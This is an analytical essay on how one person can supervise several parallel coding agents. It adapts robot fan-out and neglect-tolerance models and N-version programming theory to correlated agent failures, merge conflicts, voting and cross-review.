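# Correlated failures and interference among parallel language-model agents

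## What fan-out models assume and what parallel software agents share

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work with little step-by-step direction. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. Many developers now run several at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer with three sessions open, one building a user-interface feature, one fixing a server bug and one writing tests. When the bug-fixing session stops with a question, the developer answers it while the other two continue. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers experienced in working this way, all at one research organisation. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, apart from one developer who described handing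 small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

In the early 2000s, robotics researchers introduced fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. It is still the natural starting point for estimating how many software agents one person can supervise, but the robot models treat each robot as a separate machine with a separate job. Coding agents on one project often run on the same language model, follow the same written instructions and edit the same code, so they can fail together and their edits can conflict. Two obvious remedies are to run different models, in the hope that the agents will make different mistakes, and to give each agent its own workspace. Evidence is needed to tell whether either remedy restores the independence that the robot models assume.

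### Several agents on one project

An agent is a program built around a trained language model, called its base model. In late 2025, the software developer Simon Willison was using two agents, Claude Code on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Codex CLI on OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, often in several terminal windows at once. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) writes that he had at first doubted the idea of running agents in parallel, because somebody has to review the code and one agent already writes it faster than a person can comfortably read. He later decided that research questions and small maintenance jobs can run alongside his main work, but that he can properly review only one significant change at a time.

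Most projects keep their files in git, a program that records every change. The files and their history together form a repository. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines a branch as a parallel version of a repository. An agent can work on its own branch without disturbing the main version. Merging then applies the changes from that branch to another. A pull request "proposes merging code changes from one branch into another" (GitHub, *About pull requests*) and lets people review them before the merge.

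Putting two agents on different branches does not keep their work separate, because an ordinary working folder holds the files of only one branch at a time. Developers therefore give each agent its own working copy. Willison makes a fresh copy of the repository in a temporary folder. Git also has a built-in feature for this, the worktree, which Anthropic describes as a separate directory with its own files and branch that shares the repository's history. Worktrees separate only file edits, so two agents in two worktrees may still write to the same test database. A container separates more, because it gives a program its own file system and running processes.

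### The fan-out equation

In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed that the number of robots one person can control at once follows from two times:

FO = AT / IT

FO is the fan-out. Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes effective progress after an instruction, before it stalls, completes the command or receives a new one. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must spend on one robot before leaving it again. Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: watching all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and entering the command. For a coding agent, interaction time also includes reviewing the finished code, which Willison describes as the largest part.

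A related measure is neglect tolerance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had defined it a year earlier as the time a person can ignore a robot before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable minimum. Neglect time (NT) and activity time differ because a robot may be active while its operator is still attending to it. If O is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active, then

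AT = O × IT + NT, and so FO = O + NT / IT.

Driving a car has O = 1 and almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1. A factory robot does nothing during setup (O = 0) but then runs for days or months, so its fan-out is very large.

Olsen and Goodrich's formula, NT / IT + 1, gives one more than Olsen and Wood's equation because it counts the agent under review as well as those working. If a coding agent works for 15 minutes (NT) and then sits idle through a 5-minute review (IT), one person can keep four such agents in rotation, three working and one under review.

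To test the equation, Olsen and Wood built a simulated maze in which robots had to touch every target. The maze stayed dark until a robot had visited it. The operator controlled every robot the same way, by dragging a marker to where it should go. "Simple" robots headed straight for the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. "Bounce" robots bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as they could get closer. "Plan" robots could see a short distance around them and plotted a path. Eight people each ran eight races for prize money, with 18 robots available, 10 targets and obstacles covering 35% of the maze. Olsen and Wood deliberately provided more robots than anyone could use, so that the average number active at once would measure fan-out.

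| Robot type | Mean activity time | Mean fan-out | Computed interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

Olsen and Wood calculated the values in the last column because nobody can observe how long a person spends thinking about one robot. They divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort. Because this figure is derived from the fan-out equation, it cannot by itself confirm the equation. The real test was whether interaction effort would stay the same across robot types, since they all had the same controls. It did, in that the differences were not statistically significant. When obstacles covered only 22% of the maze, the fan-out of the plan robots rose to 9.09, and interaction effort again showed no significant difference.

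Two further competitions fit the equation less well. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, interaction effort rose by 46% for simple robots and by about 25% for the others, when it should have risen equally. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bounce robots, fan-out fell from 4.44 at the slowest speed to 1.62 at the fastest, while interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. The equation is a good first approximation, but each robot apparently needs slightly more interaction time as the team grows.

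The simulated robots also never crashed or failed. Olsen and Wood acknowledged this and argued that it would not matter, because less reliable robots would have shorter activity times. That seems right for robots that break down independently. But activity time is an average over all the robots, so it can be the same whether they stop one after another or all at once. Rotating among four agents works only if they stop one after another.

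### Where independence enters

Later work on fan-out made the independence assumption explicit. In a footnote to *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) define independent robots as robots that cannot do each other's jobs and do not affect each other's performance. They predict a team's performance by adding the average performance of its members, and note that this assumes independence.

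Their own experiment broke the rule slightly. Thirteen people supplied measurements of how the robots performed when attended to and when neglected, and another 24 each managed a team of three in simulated mazes, where any robot could collect any goal. The predictions mostly held, but in complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had parked their robots in different regions, waited for a goal to appear nearby and ignored any robot that had no goal close to it. Dependence between machines is therefore not always bad for the supervisor, because interchangeable robots can stand in for one another.

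*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) includes a link between the robots in its diagram of the system but ignores it, because the link has no effect when robots perform independent tasks, "as we assume in this paper". It leaves dependent tasks to future work. In the experiment, twelve people ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a maze. Performance peaked between four and six robots, and none of four published methods for predicting fan-out consistently matched that figure. The NT / IT + 1 formula gave higher estimates when its measurements came from larger teams, partly because people with only two robots attended to them more than they needed to, which shortened the neglect periods.

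Their robots did share a deadline. After eight minutes the maze "blew up," and any robot still inside was lost. Teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. Crandall and Cummings attribute this partly to misjudged travel times and too many robots in use near the end. The losses came when every robot needed to leave at once, which suggests that simultaneous demands hurt the larger teams, although the study was not designed to isolate that effect.

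The 2005 footnote rules out robots that affect each other, but it does not mention a single outside cause that stops several of them. Failures need not be statistically independent for the robots' averages to be added up, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when failures coincide. But each robot must perform as well in the team as it did in the tests that supplied its average, and it does so only while the supervisor reaches it in time.

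### What coding agents have in common

Parallel coding agents usually share a base model and the company that serves it. Every method Anthropic documents for running parallel agents in Claude Code uses Claude sessions as the workers, and other tools can only be attached from outside. Public data suggest the same pattern. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in 2,807 repositories. In 99.5% of the 580,913 pairs that were open in the same repository at the same time, both pull requests came from the same agent product.

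That figure somewhat overstates the uniformity because very busy repositories contribute a huge number of pairs. Of the 1,129 repositories with any overlap, 122, or about one in nine, had agents of different makes. One product can also run on different base models, and two pull requests open at the same time may have different supervisors. Individual developers may mix agents more than the pairs suggest. At least seven of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed used both Copilot and Claude, though not necessarily on the same project.

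Agents share their instructions as well. Developers write standing guidance for a project into a file, and Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* lists that file as a prerequisite for parallel work because every session reads it. The guide also recommends giving sessions a way to verify their own work so that they need less supervision. Good tests therefore increase neglect tolerance. But agents on one project typically check their work against the same tests, so a faulty test can let the same wrong behaviour through for all of them. They also start from the same codebase, including any bugs and misleading comments in it.

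Two different problems follow. The first is correlated failure, where agents fail together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. If two agents each fail on 10% of their tasks and the failures are independent, both will fail 1% of the time. Now suppose their instruction file contains the false statement that the database stores times in UTC, when it stores local time. Five agents working on unrelated features will all write code that gets times wrong by hours. The failures share a cause, and each agent would have made the same mistake working alone.

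The other kind is interference, where one agent's work damages, blocks or duplicates another's. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, gives the standard case, in which one worker changes an API (the interface through which other code calls a component) while another writes a caller for the old version. Hall points out that human developers were doing this to each other before git existed. Both pieces of work are fine alone, and the fault exists only in the combination. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the failure would still have happened if the other agents had never run. The mistake about UTC would still have happened, but the broken call would not.

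Correlated failures and interference need different remedies. Giving each agent a separate workspace does not protect the agents from a false statement in a file they all read, and using different base models does not stop one agent from calling a function that another has just renamed.

### Three layers of conflict

Interference in the code itself appears at one of three layers, which Xu and colleagues call textual, build and semantic. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (Shen and Meng, 2021) makes the same distinctions under slightly different names and gives small examples of each.

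A textual conflict arises when two branches change the same line in different ways, for instance when one sets a value to 40 and the other sets it to 20. Git cannot merge the changes automatically, so it stops until a person resolves the conflict. The same happens when one branch edits a file that the other deletes.

In a build conflict, git merges the branches without reporting a conflict, but the result does not compile. For example, one branch might add a reference to a class named B while the other renames B to B2. In Xu and colleagues' example, one branch adds a required input to a function while the other adds a call without that input.

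A semantic conflict gets past the compiler too. The merged program runs, but the changes contradict each other in behaviour. In Shen and Meng's example, each branch separately keeps a variable below 12, as the surrounding code requires, but the two edits together push it over. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) describes the general form, in which one developer's change affects data and another developer's code relies on a property of that data that no longer holds after the merge. A test can catch this before users encounter it, if somebody has written the right one. The same paper tries static analysis instead, which looks for such conflicts by examining the merged code without running it.

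Shen and Meng's method for finding these conflicts amounts to a working definition of interference. They took pairs of branches from the history of open-source projects and looked for cases where each branch compiled and passed its tests but the merged version failed. This search and manual inspection yielded 204 conflicts. The counts for each layer don't show how common that layer is, because the sample stopped at 100 textual conflicts and most of the 100 build conflicts came from one project. In 93% of the build conflicts, one branch had added a reference to something that the other had changed, removed or replaced. Three of the four semantic conflicts came from a test on one branch that no longer matched the code on the other. Four is a small sample, but a developer who has one agent fix the server while another writes tests sets up the same situation.

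### Replicated and divided work

Developers run agents in parallel for two purposes. In replicated work, several agents attempt or check the same task. jedi.be's *Parallel coding agents changing developer workflow* describes running three agents on three approaches and picking one, which falling prices have made affordable. In divided work, the agents do different tasks in the same project.

Correlated failure does different damage depending on whether agents attempt the same task or divide the work. Three attempts at one task are worth little more than one if they all contain the same mistake. Divided work has no repeated attempts to lose, so the harm is that several tasks need rescuing at the same time. Interference mostly affects divided work, since a developer who picks one of three attempts doesn't have to merge the other two.

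Developers who supervise coding agents mostly divide the work between them. Of the 14 developers in Long and colleagues' interviews, 11 split code and tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output. Two kept their agents on separate projects, and one let the agents' work overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards. Anthropic likewise tells engineers in its guide to run tasks in parallel only if they touch different files, and to give tasks that share files to a single session, one after another.

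Most of the evidence on correlated errors, however, comes from replicated work, because the easiest way to find out whether two models fail together is to give them the same questions. Replicated work is easily confused with work divided into different subtasks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), for example, uses "fan-out" for a coordinator that hands different subtasks to several agents, and requires the subtasks to be independent. But the research it cites for the benefits is about debate among several copies of a model, which is replicated work.

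These results could overstate or understate how often parallel software agents fail together, and it is hard to say which. Two models may miss the same question partly because it is hard, and agents with different tasks do not share that difficulty. But agents may share an instruction file with a false sentence in it and a codebase that changes while they work, and a set of test questions has neither.

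## Theory: how correlated failures change the load on one supervisor

Suppose eight coding agents are working on different tasks in one project, and each has a 20% chance of getting stuck and needing a person in any half hour. On average, 1.6 of them will need help (8 × 0.2) whether they get stuck separately or all together, so the fan-out equation gives the same answer in both cases.

When failures are correlated, there are more half hours in which no agent needs help, and more in which nearly all of them do. The quiet half hours don't make up for the crowded ones, because a supervisor cannot repair an agent before it breaks.

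### Measuring how strongly failures go together

Write 1 for each half hour in which an agent needs help and 0 for each in which it does not. If two agents both fail at rate p, the pairwise correlation between their records is

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation ρ between two agents' failures is 0 if they fail together exactly as often as independent agents would, and 1 if they always fail together. If each agent needs help in 20% of half hours (p = 0.2) and ρ = 0.3, both need help in 8.8% of half hours, compared with 4% if their failures were independent. When one agent is stuck, the chance that a given other agent is also stuck is 44%, up from 20%.

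ρ can understate dependence when failure rates differ. If one agent fails 5% of the time, another fails 35% of the time, and the second fails whenever the first does, the dependence is as strong as these rates allow, yet ρ is only 0.31. The log odds ratio avoids this problem. An agent's odds of failure are its chance of failing divided by its chance of not failing. The log odds ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the first agent's odds when the second has failed and its odds when the second has not. It is 0 for unrelated agents, about 1.6 for the pair with ρ = 0.3, and infinite for the pair with unequal rates. However, a small sample can easily contain no case in which only the better agent failed, which makes the estimate infinite even if the true value is finite.

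### A common shock

The simplest model of correlated failure is a common shock. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use it for parallel calls to one base model. With probability ρ, a single random draw decides the outcome for all the agents. Otherwise each agent gets its own draw. Each agent fails with probability p either way, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is exactly ρ. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) applies the same model to agents that share a base model and a prompt, mainly because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

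With ρ = 0.3, the eight agents behave independently in 70% of half hours. In the other 30%, one shared draw determines whether all eight need help or none do. None needs help in 24% of half hours (0.3 × 0.8), and all eight do in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). The mean number of agents needing help in a half hour is still 1.6.

Suppose the supervisor can deal with three agents per half hour. If the agents fail independently, more than three need help in 5.6% of half hours, and the mean number left waiting is 0.07. With the common shock, the chance of overload rises to 9.9% and the mean number left waiting rises to 0.35. Most of that increase comes from the half hours in which all eight agents stop and five have to wait. Working faster helps little. A supervisor who could handle seven agents per half hour would almost never be overloaded by independent failures, but the shock would still cause overload in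 6% of half hours.

To isolate the effect of bunched failures, the model keeps the average failure rate fixed by including half hours in which no agent fails. A real common cause, such as a provider outage, also raises the average, because it adds failures to those the agents would have had anyway.

It also starts every half hour with no backlog. At three repairs per half hour, each repair takes ten minutes. If eight agents stop together, the last one waits 70 minutes before the supervisor looks at it, and other agents may have stopped by then. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agent systems, proposes planning human oversight with the Erlang-C formula, which call centres use to predict how long callers will wait. Under SARC's rules, an escalation comes too late if the expected wait is longer than the time in which somebody could still undo the action, and the system must refuse any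 action that no person can review in time. That is a sensible rule, but Erlang-C assumes that requests arrive independently, so it will understate the waits after a shock. In the example, agents can wait a long time after a shock even though the supervisor is busy only 53% of the time on average.

### When one repair serves every agent

Failures with a common cause may need fewer repairs than the one per stuck agent assumed so far. If eight agents stop because of one false sentence in their instruction file, the supervisor may be able to correct the sentence once and restart them all.

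If the shock counts as a single repair, the chance of overload falls to about 3.9%, lower than for independent failures, so eight agents with the same problem are easier to supervise than eight with unrelated problems. The first three rows of the table are for the team of eight. The last two give the largest team one person could supervise if overload may occur in at most 6% or 10% of half hours.

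| | Independent failures | Common shock, separate repairs | Common shock, one repair for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean repairs needed | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of overload | 5.6% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Mean number left unserved | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Largest team, 6% limit | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Largest team, 10% limit | 9 | 8 | 10 |

The same correlation can thus cut the team from eight agents to three, make almost no difference, or allow one more agent, depending on how much overload the supervisor will accept and whether one repair is enough. The team drops to three because the shock alone causes overload 6% of the time in any team larger than the supervisor can serve at once. If the supervisor will accept only a lower rate than that, shrinking the team from eight to four helps very little.

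The favourable case, in which a single repair fixes every agent, probably applies to faults that stop agents early and visibly, and much less to faults that let them carry on. Even then, the supervisor has to notice that the cause is shared, and the first stuck agent looks like any other. Agents that carry on may also do damage before anyone finds the fault. If they have spent an hour writing code on a false assumption about time zones, correcting the instruction file prevents new mistakes but leaves eight branches to fix. If the shared repair takes ten minutes, the supervisor stays within the half hour only if the remaining cleanup takes at most two and a half minutes per agent, a quarter of an ordinary repair.

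### The effective number of agents

A common way to summarise correlation is to ask how many independent agents would be as informative as the n correlated ones. The answer follows from a variance. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are correct as

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here p can be the rate of success or of failure, since the formula is the same for both. Independent agents would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Correlation therefore has the same effect on the variance as shrinking the group to

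n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Eight agents with ρ = 0.3 have an effective number of 2.6. Adding more agents with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to ten language-model judges (five models with two prompts each) whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.21. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

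Correlation does not change the average load on the supervisor. Eight agents with different tasks still do eight agents' work and still need 1.6 repairs per half hour on average. But the load varies more from one half hour to the next, as the standard deviation of the number of stuck agents rises from 1.1 to 2.0. The effective number is therefore not a measure of supervision capacity. It is more useful for replicated work, where it indicates how much evidence several answers to the same question provide. Even there, Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In one of their comparisons, three strong judges with an effective number of 1.4 voted more accurately than a mixed group of eleven with an effective number of 3.8.

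### Why separately built programs fail together

Agents can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others, even if they share no fault or base model. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers had hoped that the programs would fail independently if the teams never communicated.

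Eckhardt and Lee imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it, so a high θ(x) means a hard input. Pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the other. On a given input x they fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in use, average θ(x)² over the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

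P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In every other case, programs that people wrote in complete isolation fail together more often than p² predicts. The reason is that seeing one program fail is evidence that the input is a hard one.

Suppose half of all tasks have a 5% failure rate and the other half 35%. The average failure rate p is 20%, so if failures were independent, two agents would both fail on 4% of tasks. The true figure is the average of 0.05² and 0.35², or 6.25%. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the failure rate across tasks, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives a correlation ρ of 0.14.

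Programs can fail together much more often than independence predicts even when their average failure rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they made up a distribution they thought plausible, in which about 99% of inputs gave no program any trouble and one program in ten failed on the hardest inputs. The average failure rate was 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five versions would have a failure rate below one in a billion. With the made-up distribution, reaching that rate took seventeen versions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a smaller example with five inputs and four possible programs. A program fails 0.58% of the time on average, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as independence predicts.

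These are averages over all the pairs that might have been chosen. Two particular programs may well fail on entirely different inputs, but nobody can assume in advance that they will.

Language models show the same mechanism. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough estimates of unknown quantities. It finds that one model's repeated answers to any given question are independent, but their errors correlate at 0.906 across questions because the model tends to be wrong about the same things in the same direction. As a result, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces many of the failures that coding agents share to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

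### From hard inputs to bad half hours

Eckhardt and Lee's result concerns replicated work, in which programs receive the same input. When work is divided among agents, hard tasks do not by themselves correlate the agents' failures, as long as the tasks are statistically independent.

The result applies again to divided work when a temporary condition makes every task harder, such as a half-finished change to a component they all use. Suppose conditions are good half the time, when each of the eight agents has a 5% chance of getting stuck, and bad the other half, when the chance is 35%. The mean is still 1.6, and ρ is 0.14, less than half its value in the common-shock example. Yet overload is more likely, at 14.7% compared with 9.9% for the shock. It is also milder, and the mean number left unserved is 0.21 compared with 0.35.

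So knowing ρ is not enough to predict a supervisor's load. The shock model is all or nothing, while bad conditions only make failure more likely. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models this gradual effect with a hidden factor. Each model's score on an item combines a part common to all the models with a part of its own, and the model errs if the score crosses a threshold. In that paper, ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is not interchangeable with the correlation between failures. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single coefficient could capture all of this, so they worked with the full distribution of θ.

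### Different methods

Four years later, Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs built by different methods, for example in different programming languages. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty. If programs built by methods A and B have average failure rates p_A and p_B, then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

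The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs built by different methods could in principle fail together less often than independent ones. Running agents on different base models is an attempt to exploit this.

Keep method A at 5% on one half of the tasks and 35% on the other, and let B have the same average of 20%:

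| B's failure rate on the two halves | Covariance | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 35% | +0.0225 | 6.25% |
| 15% and 25% | +0.0075 | 4.75% |
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 4.00% |
| 35% and 5% | −0.0225 | 1.75% |

In the second row, mixing A and B is better than running A twice. But two programs built by B would both fail on only 4.25% of tasks, so a developer who knew these numbers would use B for both. When two methods are equally reliable, a mixed pair is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the average of the two uniform pairs. Littlewood and colleagues add that a second method with a very different failure pattern can still make things worse if it is much less reliable. They also note that the guarantee fails for a majority vote among three programs, where mixing methods can be worse than using one.

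The arrangement in the last row would also help a supervisor. In the earlier example of eight agents with good and bad conditions, suppose that four agents run on one model and four on another, and that conditions that are bad for one model are always good for the other. The chance of overload then falls from 14.7% to 4.0%, which is lower than for independent failures.

Littlewood and colleagues suspect that a negative covariance may be "little more than an interesting mathematical curiosity". Littlewood and Miller had computed the correlation from two experiments with real programs and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but the negative case was rather contrived. A smaller positive covariance is a more reasonable hope, and we would have to measure it to know how much smaller.

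### Voting

If several agents attempt the same task, they can vote on the answer, which in principle saves the supervisor from checking each attempt. Under the common-shock model a vote among N agents, each with failure rate ε, goes wrong with probability

ρε + (1 − ρ) × P(a majority of N independent agents fail).

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not, because when the shock makes all the agents wrong, they all vote for the same mistake. With ε = 0.2, a vote among five independent agents fails 5.8% of the time, and a vote among eleven fails 1.2% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, the failure rates rise to 10.1% and 6.8%, and adding more agents cannot bring the rate below 6%.

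That floor of ρε is specific to the common-shock model. In general, a very large vote fails on the tasks where each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, a limit that Eckhardt and Lee had also derived. If half the tasks have a 5% failure rate and half have 35%, there are no such tasks, and enough votes remove almost every failure even though ρ is 0.14. If instead about a third of tasks have a failure rate just above 50% and the rest about 4%, a single agent fails 20% of the time and ρ is 0.3, but a large vote fails on about 35% of tasks. Anchan and Sen prove that for ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, the floor can lie anywhere from 0 to 35%. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed a case in which seven software versions were better than any larger number.

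The analysis so far counts a vote as lost whenever most attempts are wrong, but the correct answer may still get the most votes if the wrong attempts differ from one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that the limit on voting accuracy for repeated samples from one model is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. It also reports that models often concentrate on a single wrong answer, in which case extra samples only reinforce the mistake.

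Anchan and Sen use the floor to compare two ways of spending the same computing budget: N separate attempts combined by voting, or one attempt that thinks N times as long. Longer thinking also has a floor, because some errors remain however long the model thinks. For large N, the option with the lower floor makes fewer errors. In their illustration, one attempt fails 16.1% of the time at the basic budget, and unlimited thinking would reduce that to 8%. Under the common shock, separate attempts have a floor of 16.1% × ρ, which is below 8% as long as ρ is below 0.497. In their numerical checks with 3 to 201 attempts, voting did better every time at correlations of 0 and 0.2 and worse every time at 0.5 and 0.8. Anchan and Sen made up the curve for how errors fall with longer thinking, so 0.497 is not a threshold to apply to real agents. The comparison does show that a developer with highly correlated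 agents may do better to give one of them more time.

### Checking each other's work

Votes suit questions with a single right answer. Two correct versions of the same feature rarely match line for line, so coding agents more often review each other's work. Shared errors weaken reviews too. Anchan and Sen give the share of failures that a checker catches as

q_eff = q(1 − ρ_gv),

where q is the share it would catch if its errors had nothing to do with the author's, and ρ_gv is the probability that author and checker share the cause of the failure. Despite the symbol, ρ_gv is a probability and not a correlation.

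Suppose an agent fails on 20% of tasks, a checker catches 80% of those failures, and each caught failure gets one retry that is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the agent and checker share no causes of failure, the failure rate falls to 7.2%. If they share the cause of half the failures, and the checker misses all of those, it catches only 40% of failures and the rate falls to 13.6%. Even that is probably optimistic, because a retry by the same agent may repeat the mistake.

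The failures that get through are worse for the supervisor than those in the overload example, because an agent whose wrong work has passed review doesn't ask for help as a stuck agent does. The list of requests stays short and the agents seem to need less attention than they do, until somebody finds the fault and has to repair everything built on it. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker that starts with a fresh context may share fewer causes of failure with the agent that did the work than that agent would if it checked its own work. They call this plausible but not established.

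### A claim to tolerate almost complete correlation

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits a job into small steps, has several models attempt each step and takes a vote. They calculate that eleven agents that each fail 5% of the time could meet a target taken from manufacturing, at most 3.4 errors per million steps, with correlations of up to about 0.99.

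Their own bound contradicts this. It is the common-shock formula again,

P(vote fails) ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρp,

where p is the failure rate of one agent and P_ind is the failure rate of the vote if the agents were independent. Call the target T. Requiring the right-hand side to be no more than T and solving for ρ gives

ρ ≤ (T − P_ind) / (p − P_ind).

The paper instead has (p − T) / (p − P_ind), which is 1 minus the correct expression. The algebra appears to be reversed, so the result limits 1 − ρ rather than ρ. Substituting ρ = 0.99 into the bound confirms the problem, since it gives a failure rate of 4.95%, hardly better than one agent and more than 14,000 times the target.

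With eleven agents, no correlation is tolerable, because the vote fails 5.8 times per million even when the agents fail independently. For these inputs, the formula as printed gives a value slightly above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. With thirteen agents, the number required at a 5% failure rate according to the paper, the highest tolerable ρ is about 0.00005. Adding more agents never raises it above 0.00007.

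Patel and colleagues estimate the correlation between models from different families at about 0.08 and describe this as well below the tolerance threshold. It is more than a thousand times too high, and the bound then allows about 4,000 errors per million. They report reaching 3.4 per million on three kinds of business task. This is possible under the bound, since a correlation of 0.08 could come from tasks of uneven difficulty on which most attempts are still right. But the vote's success then depends on how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and a single shared fault of the common-shock kind would undo it. Their reported error rate for five agents, 0.11%, is also almost exactly what independent errors would produce, whereas a common shock with ρ = 0.08 would give about 0.5%. With that common shock, seven agents would still have an error rate of 0.42%, and no number of agents would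 bring it below 0.4%.

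## Theory: how clashes between agents change the load on one supervisor

Clashes between agents create extra work for the supervisor. The amount depends on how many agents share the project and how closely their tasks are connected. The fan-out equation omits this work because it includes only the time spent on each agent separately.

Robotics researchers ran into the same gap, first when robots crowded each other and later when robots had to act together.

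### When the task runs out of room

In the first trials of their maze experiment, Olsen and Wood started every robot in the same corner. Only a few robots could work at once along the frontier between the explored and unexplored parts of the maze. People kept steering the robots in front and rarely brought up others from behind as the frontier widened. Fan-out was low, although nothing was wrong with the robots or the controls. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, when a task does not warrant as many robots as the person could control. They solved it by spreading the robots evenly around the edge of the maze, which they admit is less realistic for a search.

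Saturation also set in when people could see the whole maze from the start, because steering to known targets occupies fewer robots than exploring. For this reason, people in the races could not see the whole maze at the start. The number of active robots still fell as the targets ran out.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suspected the same effect in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, in which people used six robots to search five buildings for bombs. Individuals averaged 3.47 active robots, and pairs averaged 4.38 between them. Pairs found 7.1 bombs and individuals 5.0, so a second person did not double the result. However, only eight people worked alone, the shortfall per person was not statistically significant, and the number of buildings did not vary.

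A software project is saturated when it has fewer separable tasks than the supervisor has agents. If all the open work is in the payment module, a fifth agent must either wait or edit files that the others are editing. Saturation is probably worse in software than in robotics, because a surplus robot behind a crowded frontier mostly stands idle, while a surplus coding agent keeps producing changes that somebody has to review and reconcile.

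### Coordination demand

Some tasks require robots to act together. Suppose two robots push a box, each at a different corner. When one pushes, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. Each robot's neglect time therefore depends on what the other does.

Michael Lewis and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect tolerance model to cover such tasks. They divided a robot's neglect time (NT) into free time (FT) and occupied time (OT). Occupied time is the time the operator spends controlling other robots to keep them in step with this one. Coordination demand (CD) is the occupied share of neglect time:

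CD = ΣOT / NT = 1 − ΣFT / NT.

Coordination demand is 0 for independent robots and 1 if the operator never has a free moment. If a coding agent works for 50 minutes between reviews, and the supervisor spends 10 of those minutes adjusting other agents' work to fit its changes, the agent's coordination demand is 0.2. The supervisor can spend the other 40 minutes on unrelated agents.

In the first experiment, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box down a hallway, with eight minutes for each attempt. They could work on a simple matching task in any spare time. When they had to steer both robots directly, none of them managed any of the matching task, so coordination demand was 1. This was almost inevitable, because the box stops as soon as nobody is steering.

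In the other two conditions, people could set destinations for both robots and let them move at the same time, which left free time. Two identical robots took less of their attention than one normal robot and one less capable one. In the mixed pair, coordination demand rose even for the normal robot, which had not changed. Mixing strong and weak coding agents might similarly increase the demand on their supervisor.

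The second experiment required looser cooperation. Nineteen people searched a damaged building for victims with three "explorer" robots, which could map but had no cameras, and three "inspector" robots, which had only cameras. A person could mark a victim only where an explorer had already mapped the area. In one condition the explorers could scan 20 metres and in another only 5 metres. In a third, the range was again 5 metres, but each explorer automatically followed one inspector.

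People found more victims with the long-range scanners than with the short-range ones. Automatic following reduced the inspectors' coordination demand and the total time people spent on control. It also seemed to increase the number of victims found, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

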